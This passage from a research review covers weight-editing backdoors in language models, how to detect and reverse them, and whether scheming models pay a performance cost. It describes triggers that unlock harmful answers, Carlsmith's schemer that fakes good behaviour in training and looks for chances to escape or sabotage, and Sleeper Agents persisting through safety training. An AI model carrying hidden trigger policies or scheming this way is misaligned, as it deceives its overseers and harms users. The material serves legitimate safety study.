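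The theorem assumes that the trigger is fixed and that test prompts are drawn at random from the same source as the prompts used to measure n, so it does not cover prompts that someone picks because they resemble the trigger. It also assumes an exact threshold. Llama and the non-transformer model Mamba have no bias terms in which to store one, so Sutton and colleagues use a direction along which all prompts have almost the same component, and treat the small variation as negligible. The theorem covers only the detector, not any harm from overwriting the hidden unit that the detector replaces.

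The sample used to estimate n also can't support a guarantee much stronger than a bound of 0.007%. Its 20,000 Wikipedia prompts form about 200 million pairs, and a single close pair among them would be enough to give that bound.

Sutton and colleagues tested the theory with edits that correct wrong answers to single prompts. When they made 1,000 edits one at a time, almost no other prompt from the same dataset set off the detector in middle and later layers. Early layers had a lower intrinsic dimension and a weaker guarantee. In a test on up to 10,000 texts from another source, the detectors never fired by accident in Llama 3 8B or GPT-J, and fired on 0.016% of texts in Mamba.

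They also put 10,000 edits into one additional block, which makes the model larger, unlike an edit to existing weights. The table compares the rate of false alarms on other factual prompts with the bound, both in per cent.

| Model | Measured false alarms | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| GPT-J | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The paper counts a prompt as a false alarm if any detector responds, but the theorem limits each detector's false alarm rate separately. So the bound is much looser than the table suggests. It is most useful for comparing layers and models, because the actual rates are lower.

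Replacing a hidden unit also disturbed the model less than a single ROME edit did. On text the original model had written in response to other prompts, one ROME edit raised perplexity by 3.6% in Llama 3 8B and 6.8% in GPT-J, while the replacement raised it by less than 0.1% in both. However, ROME is also meant to change the answer to rephrased questions, while Sutton and colleagues target one exact prompt.

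That difference matters for backdoors because their triggers usually have to work in many texts, and covering those texts would take a wider angle or several detectors. Making the threshold ten times as loose raised the bound to roughly 10% or more in most layers. The theorem does not apply to BadEdit or Concept-ROT, since their edited matrices have no threshold.

### Recovering an edit from the weights before and after

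Anyone who has both the original and the edited weights can find an edit by subtracting one from the other. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed how to recover the edited subject from this difference, and then use the subject to recover the question and the model's original answer. They were concerned that developers who use editing to remove someone's personal data might accidentally reveal whose data they had removed. An auditor could use the same method to check what an update does.

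If the new keys are linearly independent, and so are the gaps between the target and current outputs, the rank of the difference between the edited and original weights equals the number of facts stored in the batch. Rounding the saved weights adds small differences in every direction, so the analyst has to count only the components that stand out. A low rank doesn't prove that someone used a locate-and-edit method, because merging a small LoRA adapter into the weights also produces a low-rank difference.

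The next step undoes the distortion caused by the preservation constraint. MEMIT's formula can be rearranged as

Δ = R (I + Kᵀ C⁻¹ K)⁻¹ Kᵀ C⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying on the right by C cancels the C⁻¹ at the end, so every row of ΔC is a mixture of the edited keys. The two-dimensional example from the first section shows this for a rank-one edit. The bottom row of its change was (0.4, 1.6), and C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Multiplying gives (1.6, 1.6), which points exactly along the edited key, (1, 1).

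The analyst then runs the original model on a list of candidate subjects and measures how much of each candidate's key lies in the space of recovered keys. With one edit, this score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the candidate's key and the recovered key. In the example, the true key scores 1 and an unrelated key (0, 1) scores 0.71. Without the multiplication by C, the true key would score 0.86 and the unrelated key 0.97, so the analyst would pick the wrong subject.

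Sun and colleagues try many prompt templates with each recovered subject to find the question. An edit usually makes the model's next-word prediction much less uncertain, so they rank templates by how far the uncertainty fell relative to the uncertainty that remains. The original model's response to the top-ranked templates gives the old answer, and the edited model's should give the planted one.

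The method identified the right subject in all 30 single ROME edits tested, a small sample with five edits for each combination of three models and two datasets. The next table gives results, in per cent, for MEMIT with 100 CounterFact facts in a batch. The candidate lists had about 2,000 subjects and 1,000 templates.

| Model | Subject found from weights | Subject found from outputs only | Template in top 20 | Original answer in top 20 |
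|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95 | 88 | 99 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 99 | 68 | 94 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 94 | 59 | 97 | 81 |

In the two newer models, the weights reveal the subject of an edit much more reliably than the outputs do. Recovering the exact question is harder. The right template ranked first in only about half of cases, and on a second dataset, zsRE, it ranked in the top 20 in 55 to 83% of cases. Some failures occurred because the edit affected more than the intended fact. For example, an edit about where a band was formed also increased the model's confidence about the location of the band's "headquarters".

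The analyst needs both sets of weights, the editing method and its settings, an estimate of C, and candidate lists that contain the right answers. C is the easiest to supply. For MEMIT, estimating C from 100 text samples worked about as well as using the usual 100,000, and the source of the text made little difference. Expanding the list of candidate subjects to 10 million names lowered recall by at most 3%.

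The candidate list is the method's weak point when the edit is a backdoor. Sun and colleagues tested fact edits, where the subject's key barely changes with the wording around it. BadEdit's triggers produce different keys in different texts, and a trigger can be an arbitrary string that no list of names includes. The algebra should still apply to BadEdit, which uses MEMIT's formula, so ΔC in its lowest edited layer would contain only mixtures of trigger keys and clean keys. For a Concept-ROT edit, the same calculation should return the concept vector, which an analyst could compare with vectors for a list of suspected subjects. Their paper doesn't report a test on either kind of backdoor, so the high recall for facts is only indirect evidence that the method would find triggers.

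### Tracing and reversing an edit from the edited weights

A person who downloads a model may have no trustworthy original to compare it with. Earlier detection methods didn't need the original, but they needed a list of facts that someone might have edited. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to work without the original model or such a list. They focused on rank-one edits and treated identifying the planted answer and restoring the original answer as separate tasks.

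To recover the planted answer from an edited matrix, researchers insert the matrix into the model, feed the model a fixed, meaningless input and train other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the answer. The training set has 600 matrices, each with one known edit. After training, the model can output the planted answer for a matrix it hasn't seen, even when the edit concerns a kind of fact that was missing from the training set.

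The second task needs no training. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one parts ordered by size. An edit strong enough to override the model's answer is likely to be among the largest parts, so Youssef and colleagues delete those. In GPT-2 XL the largest part was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several parts.

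The table gives results for ROME edits as percentages. The last two columns use whichever number of deleted parts restored the most answers, between 11 and 15 depending on the model.

| Model | Planted answer named, familiar kinds of fact | Planted answer named, new kinds of fact | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
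| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Removing the planted answer is easier than restoring the old one, and both are harder in the newer models. An answer counts as restored if the next token matches the original model's. After the deletion, Llama 3 8B did about as well on six general tasks as it had with the edit in place, so the repair seems to do little further harm.

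To name the planted answer, a defender has to know which matrix to examine and which editing method to imitate, and make 600 example edits to the same model. Making those edits normally requires an unedited copy, and a defender who has one could instead subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. The reversal method is more useful to an ordinary downloader because it requires only the suspect matrix. The downloader would still have to choose how many parts of the matrix to delete without knowing the right answers, although for ROME the results changed little once the number passed about ten.

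Results for other kinds of edit depend on the editing method. With MEND, which trains a separate network to compute the weight changes, tracing identified over 99% of planted answers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For single MEMIT edits, it identified 91% in Qwen2.5 7B, about the same as for ROME, but only 66% in Mistral 7B. Reversal restored at most 55% of original answers in Qwen and 75% in Mistral. With AlphaEdit, tracing identified only 2% of planted answers in GPT-2 XL and 3% in Llama 3 8B. Reversal restored 81% and 64% of original answers, respectively, but this required deleting 475 of the 1,600 parts in each edited GPT-2 XL matrix and 2,162 of 4,096 in Llama's. The test of general abilities deleted only 15 parts from one matrix, so it is weak evidence that a model would keep those abilities after such a large deletion.

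Youssef and colleagues also looked for signs that a matrix had been edited at all. They deleted between zero and 15 of the matrix's largest parts and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 ordinary texts. GPT-J averaged 1.37 continuations with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones, while Llama 3 8B averaged 1.36 and 1.84. The averages differ, but they don't give the error rate a defender would need before rejecting a model on this basis.

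A simpler sign of an edit appeared only in the older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In these models, a ROME edit moves over 80% of the matrix's rows in the same direction, which makes the rows much more alike, so the edited layer stands out from the model's other layers. In Llama 3 8B, about half the rows move in each direction, and their similarity hardly changes.

All these tests used edited facts. BadEdit builds on MEMIT, so the MEMIT results are a better guide to how well reversal would work on it than the higher figures for ROME.

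## What the measured costs say about a hidden conditional policy

A hidden conditional policy is a rule in a model's weights that changes the model's behaviour under some condition and that ordinary testing does not reveal. Every backdoor described so far is a simple policy of this kind, so the published measurements give some idea of what a model loses by carrying one. The table compares ten cases. Changes in clean performance are in percentage points, except for MEGen's summaries, for which the table gives ROUGE-1 scores. A dash means the main results give no figure. The AlpacaEval scores come from the later tests by Yin and colleagues.

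| Attack and model | Condition | Planted behaviour | Examples | Success (%) | Change in clean performance | Fluency or writing | Behaviour without the trigger | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit, GPT-2 XL | Rare word | Label or fact | 15 | 99.8–100 | −0.6 to +0.3 | Replies 97.8% similar | – | False triggers, perplexity |
| BadEdit, Falcon-7B | Rare word | Label or fact | 15 | 97.8–100 | −3.2 to 0.0 | Replies 99.5% similar | – | False triggers, unrelated tasks |
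| MEGen, Llama 2 7B | Word in the instruction | Harmful content in a summary | 5–30 | 91.6–98.0 | −1.0 to −0.4 (ROUGE-1) | – | 0.6–1.4% | Fluency of answers, unrelated tasks |
| MEGen, Baichuan2 7B | Word in the instruction | Harmful content in a review task | 5 | 99.8 | −19.2 | – | 0.45% | Fluency of answers, unrelated tasks |
| Concept-ROT, Gemma 7B | Subject | Refusal | 50 | 94.8 | −0.1 | – | 78% of physics questions after a chemistry edit | Ordinary replies |
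| Concept-ROT, Mistral 7B | Subject | Refusal | 50, plus 50 controls | 91.1 | −3.0 | – | – | Ordinary replies |
| JailbreakEdit, Llama 2 7B | Rare word | Answers to harmful requests | Generated prompts | 62.9 | Under 1 (MMLU) | AlpacaEval 14.0 → 5.1 | 10.1% → 10.9% | Near misses of the trigger |
| JailbreakEdit, Vicuna 7B | Rare word | Answers to harmful requests | Generated prompts | 86.8 | Under 1 (MMLU) | – | 39.5% → 47.5% | Ordinary replies |
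| DualEdit, Llama 3.1 8B | Word | Answers to harmful requests | 10 | 59–88 | −1.9 | – | 9–34% → 12–20% | Ordinary replies |
| DualEdit, Qwen2.5 7B | Word | Answers to harmful requests | 10 | 66–75 | −3.0 | AlpacaEval 32.6 → 19.8 | 13–31% → 14–18% | Near misses of the trigger |

### Mostly under a point, with exceptions

Several groups found performance losses of less than one point. BadEdit changed GPT-2 XL's clean scores by at most 0.6 points, Concept-ROT without control data changed benchmark averages by at most 0.3 points, and JailbreakEdit changed MMLU scores by less than one point. These attacks use different triggers and plant different behaviours, but each has a preservation constraint and stores too few associations for much damage to build up.

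The exceptions are too common to ignore. On CounterFact, BadEdit lowered the scores of three larger models by 1.1 to 3.2 points. Concept-ROT with control data lowered Mistral's score by 3.0 points. Grimes and colleagues say they had trouble finding good concept vectors for Mistral, but with control data, Llama 3.1's average also fell from 69.6 to 68.4, so the problem isn't confined to one model. The table also shows losses of well over a point for MEGen on Baichuan2 and for DualEdit on both models.

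Vicuna is a different kind of exception, because its MMLU score hardly changed but its rate of answering harmful requests without the trigger rose by eight points. MMLU tests knowledge, whereas the edit weakened refusals, the behaviour closest to the planted one. The stereotyped sentences that Chen and colleagues inserted had similar side effects. A small loss on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an edit has not changed related behaviour.

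### How small a loss could the tests detect?

Li and colleagues tested BadEdit on the SST-2 validation set, which has 872 sentences from film reviews. Without examples in the prompt, unedited GPT-2 XL classified 57.8% of them correctly. Another 872 sentences would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for right-or-wrong questions as

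√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. Here it is √(0.578 × 0.422/872), or about 1.7 points.

The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score alone, because both scores vary. If each model had been tested on its own random set of 872 sentences, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 1.7, or 2.4 points. The usual 95% margin would be 1.96 times that, or about 4.7 points, so a measured loss of four points could be due to chance.

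Testing both models on the same sentences narrows this a great deal, since a sentence that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Let b be the number of sentences that only the unedited model gets right, and c the number that only the edited model gets right. The loss is (b − c)/n, and when it is small its standard error is about

√(b + c)/n

Sentences on which the two models agree drop out of the calculation. The next table applies it to 872 sentences. The last column uses the common rule that a test detects a loss of 2.8 standard errors about 80% of the time.

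| How the models compare | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Loss detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentences, models disagree on 2% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Same sentences, models disagree on 5% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Same sentences, models disagree on 10% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Different sentences for each model | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

Li and colleagues used the same sentences for both models, but their tables give only total scores, so a reader can't tell which row applies. GPT-J's score rose from 64.22% to 64.33%, which is one sentence out of 872. The edit may have changed a single answer, or it may have corrected 41 answers and spoiled 40. In the second case the standard error would be a full point, and the edit would have done much more to the model than the total suggests. (GPT-2 XL's fall from 86.12% to 86.08% with examples in the prompt is a third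 of a sentence, so at least one of those figures must be an average over several runs or a misprint.)

Finding no significant loss does not show that the loss is small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this with equivalence bounds, which researchers set before the test. To claim that an edit lowers a score by less than one point, they would have to show that the whole margin of error lies within one point of zero. If the original and edited models disagreed on 5% of sentences, this would take about 1,900 sentences, even if the measured loss were exactly zero. Without pairing the two models' results on each sentence, it would take nearly 19,000.

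Reading tests need more care, because each passage comes with several questions and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. CoQA has the same structure. BadEdit lowered GPT-2 XL's CoQA exact-match score by 0.2 points but raised its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 55.90 to 56.16. Both changes are probably noise. Underestimated errors seem to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

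Randomly sampling replies also adds noise. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In the JailbreakEdit tests, which used sampled replies, Llama 2's rate without the trigger rose by ten requests out of 1,174, which could easily be noise. Averaging several replies to each request would reduce this noise. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, sampling four replies per question instead of one halves the variance of the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems, pairing gives a standard error of about 4 points, and averaging as well cuts it to 1 or 2.

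For tasks with one-word answers, researchers can avoid sampling noise by scoring the probability that the model gives to the correct word. This would also help them study edits, since a small disturbance changes probabilities before it changes any answers.

Testing a model on more questions can't remove the variation between edits. Most papers report one clean score for each setting, although a different trigger or set of examples would have produced a different edit. Chen and colleagues, however, repeated their fact edits to Llama 3 8B five times. The average loss on BoolQ was 1.3 points for misinformation and 2.5 for corrections. Both were more than three times the standard error across edits, so these small losses are probably real. The 0.4-point loss for bias edits was within one standard error.

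The largest exceptions are clear even without pairing. After the edit in *DualEdit*, Llama 3.1 classified 754 of the 872 SST-2 sentences correctly, down from 793, a loss of about three standard errors. Qwen2.5's 7.1-point loss on the harder science questions is about five standard errors if the test used the standard set of 1,172 questions. The eight-point rise that Chen and colleagues measured for Vicuna over 1,174 requests is about four standard errors. The evidence for these changes is stronger than the evidence that other edits lower scores by less than a point. The BadEdit scores rule out heavy damage to GPT-2 XL on these tasks, such as the 11-point loss on CoQA after BadNet training, but they can't distinguish a half-point loss from no loss.

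### What the tests leave out

The models in the table date from 2019 to 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. They mostly produced short outputs, such as a label, a fact, a one-word refusal or a reply of at most 30 tokens. The few measurements of longer writing include some of the largest losses, so the tests of short outputs probably understate the loss.

Researchers' choice of which settings to report can also make an attack look less damaging than it is. Suppose five versions of an attack do equal damage, and each measured loss has an independent error of 0.8 points. If a paper reports only the version with the best clean score, that version will look about 0.9 points better than it is, on average. Li and colleagues compared batch sizes on SST-2 and CounterFact, two of the tasks in their main results. They mainly compared attack success, so the clean scores may not be biased, but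 a batch size chosen this way will probably have a lower success rate on new tasks.

None of these tests ran the edited model as an agent on a long task, where many actions depend on each other. Small losses could matter much more there. If a task needs 100 steps in a row to succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 99.5% of the time finishes 61% of tasks, while one that succeeds 99% of the time finishes 37%. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes would lose less. A half-point loss on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how much an edited model would lose on such tasks.

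### The argument that concealed aims are costly

The size of these losses is relevant to an argument about models that hide their aims. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked whether ordinary training might produce "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training. One reason for doubt is that a schemer has to do work that other models don't.

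Carlsmith divides this work into three kinds. The model has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should perform well in training. It has to keep checking whether it could now escape or take control, and tell real opportunities from traps humans have set. If it also wants to undermine its overseers in the meantime, for example by inserting flaws into code, it has to leave no evidence and keep its cover story consistent. All this uses computation that could have gone into the task, so a model without the hidden aim would score slightly better, and training would tend to favour it.

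Carlsmith estimates how much computation scheming takes by imagining a network that can perform at most 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If deciding to perform well in training takes ten of those steps, the schemer uses about 0.1% of its computation on that decision. Checking for opportunities would add to this.

However, Carlsmith expects schemers to have a small advantage in capacity. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to scheme, so training could settle on one that is easy to encode, while a model that sincerely pursues the intended goal has to encode that particular goal. To estimate the maximum saving, Carlsmith supposes that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. The saving could be much smaller, because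 both kinds of model need to understand honesty anyway. Under one set of assumptions, pointing the model's motivation at a more complex concept takes at most 50 extra parameters.

Carlsmith therefore expects the extra computation to hurt performance more than the saved capacity helps it. The two percentages differ by a factor of a thousand, but they are shares of different things, and comparing them doesn't show how much performance a model loses with either. Carlsmith calls the calculation initial and hazy, and notes that a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task or reuse a conclusion it reached earlier. Both differences could also be too small to matter if training doesn't optimise hard enough to respond to them.

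Benchmarks can't show whether a performance loss of this size matters. If two models disagree on 1% of questions, it takes about 78,000 questions to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 points. Training can use far more examples than that, so a loss too small to show up on any test in the table might still influence what training selects, depending on the slack.

### Storing a condition and running a strategy

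The strongest case against the cost argument starts with how small the edits are. A rank-one edit to Llama 3 8B takes 18,432 numbers to describe, less than a fiftieth of Carlsmith's ceiling for one concept, and adds no computation. The attackers used a fixed formula and did not search for the least harmful way to store the condition, whereas training adjusts every weight and might find a less harmful one. The measured losses are therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the loss from such a condition in these models than as an estimate of the smallest possible loss.

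Edits can also reuse what a model has already learned. Concept-ROT linked an existing direction in the model to a new response, and the edits that switch off refusals rely on knowledge the model already has. A capable model probably also has concepts for training, testing and deception. A hidden aim might need very little extra capacity if it only has to link existing concepts.

Carlsmith mentions that a model might work out once that it should behave well in training, and then remember that conclusion. If training fixed the conclusion in its weights, the model could follow a stored rule instead of repeating the reasoning, and its cost on ordinary inputs would be closer to that of a backdoor. However, Carlsmith notes that training might keep the rule and discard the aim that led to it.

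Further training may also do little to remove a conditional policy that it never triggers. Li and colleagues' backdoors mostly survived mild training on clean data, and Grimes and colleagues report that theirs persisted through further safety training. Much stronger clean training did remove BadEdit backdoors in later tests, but it also changed the weights a lot, so those tests don't show that the backdoors were removed because of their own cost.

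The strongest case for the cost argument is that none of the edited models plans, weighs up when to act or reasons about how to avoid discovery, as Carlsmith describes a schemer doing. The attacker chooses the target and decides when to supply the trigger. A schemer would have to recognise a safe opportunity by itself, perhaps one unlike anything in its training, and distinguish it from a test designed to look the same. No fixed word marks such an opportunity, and even a simple subject trigger can be imprecise. The model with the chemistry edit, for example, also refused most physics questions. A schemer that made such errors would reveal itself, and its developers could then train against the behaviour.

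The lack of added computation is also weaker evidence than it first appears. A standard transformer of fixed size does the same number of multiplications per token whatever its weights are, so a schemer of the same size would add none either. The cost Carlsmith has in mind is the work on the task that the model could have done with the same steps. An edit uses one lookup, or a few in consecutive layers, and the rest of the model then runs as usual, so it gives little evidence about how much task work a long chain of reasoning in the same layers would displace. If the model did that reasoning in writing, it would also need extra tokens, which take time to generate and which overseers could read.

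The table gives some support to the idea that inserting more demanding behaviour does more damage to the model. Edits that changed a label or produced a one-word refusal mostly caused small losses, while several edits that overrode refusals did more damage to general scores or ordinary writing. The models, tests and methods all differ, so these results are hard to compare directly. SteerEdit also overrode refusals but kept 97 to 99% of the models' usefulness, so a poor choice of stored value may have caused much of the damage in the earlier attacks.

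In both readings, an attacker's edit shows that a hidden conditional policy can exist in a model, but not whether training would produce one.

Grimes and colleagues used both their edit and ordinary fine-tuning to train models to answer harmful requests when a trigger word is present. Without the trigger, the edited models answered at rates within about a percentage point of the unedited models' rates, a difference of at most two requests out of 159. The five fine-tuned models answered between 86 and 98% of requests without the trigger, because they had learned to answer harmful requests whether or not the word was present.

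This suggests that training does not add a condition unless something in the training favours one. In that experiment, nothing in the fine-tuning effectively penalised harmful answers when the trigger was absent. Safety training does penalise the harmful answers that come up during training. It could remove the behaviour entirely, or it could teach the model to limit the behaviour to inputs the training doesn't cover. Which of these is easier depends partly on the resources needed to store a condition, but also on the order of training, the examples and the model's initial behaviour.

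### A trained policy that includes reasoning

*Sleeper Agents* comes closer to the case that Carlsmith describes. Hubinger and colleagues planted the coding backdoor that depends on the year, and they also taught some models to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process before they answered. The backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training. They persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned the deceptive reasoning.

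The hidden policy still persisted when Hubinger and colleagues trained models to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning. This supports the idea that a model can turn a strategy into something more like a stored rule, which would not need the extra tokens. But the policy could still depend on reasoning inside the model's layers, and it only had to handle the kinds of situation covered in training. Recognising a new opportunity to act could still require fresh reasoning.

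The researchers chose the policy, as in the editing attacks, and supplied the condition, the behaviour and the examples of deceptive reasoning. The result therefore shows that a model can keep such a policy, but not that training would produce one that nobody had designed. The training took far more text than an edit needs, but the amount of text doesn't measure how much ability the model lost or how much of its computation the finished policy uses.

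Researchers could train three copies of one model on equal amounts of data to compare how much performance is lost by storing a condition and by following a strategy. The first copy would have no hidden policy, the second would store a simple condition, and the third would have to judge for itself when acting was safe. Paired tests on long tasks could show whether the third copy performs worse than the second. Further training on ordinary tasks, with no examples that trigger either policy, would then show whether that difference is large enough for training to remove the third copy's policy.
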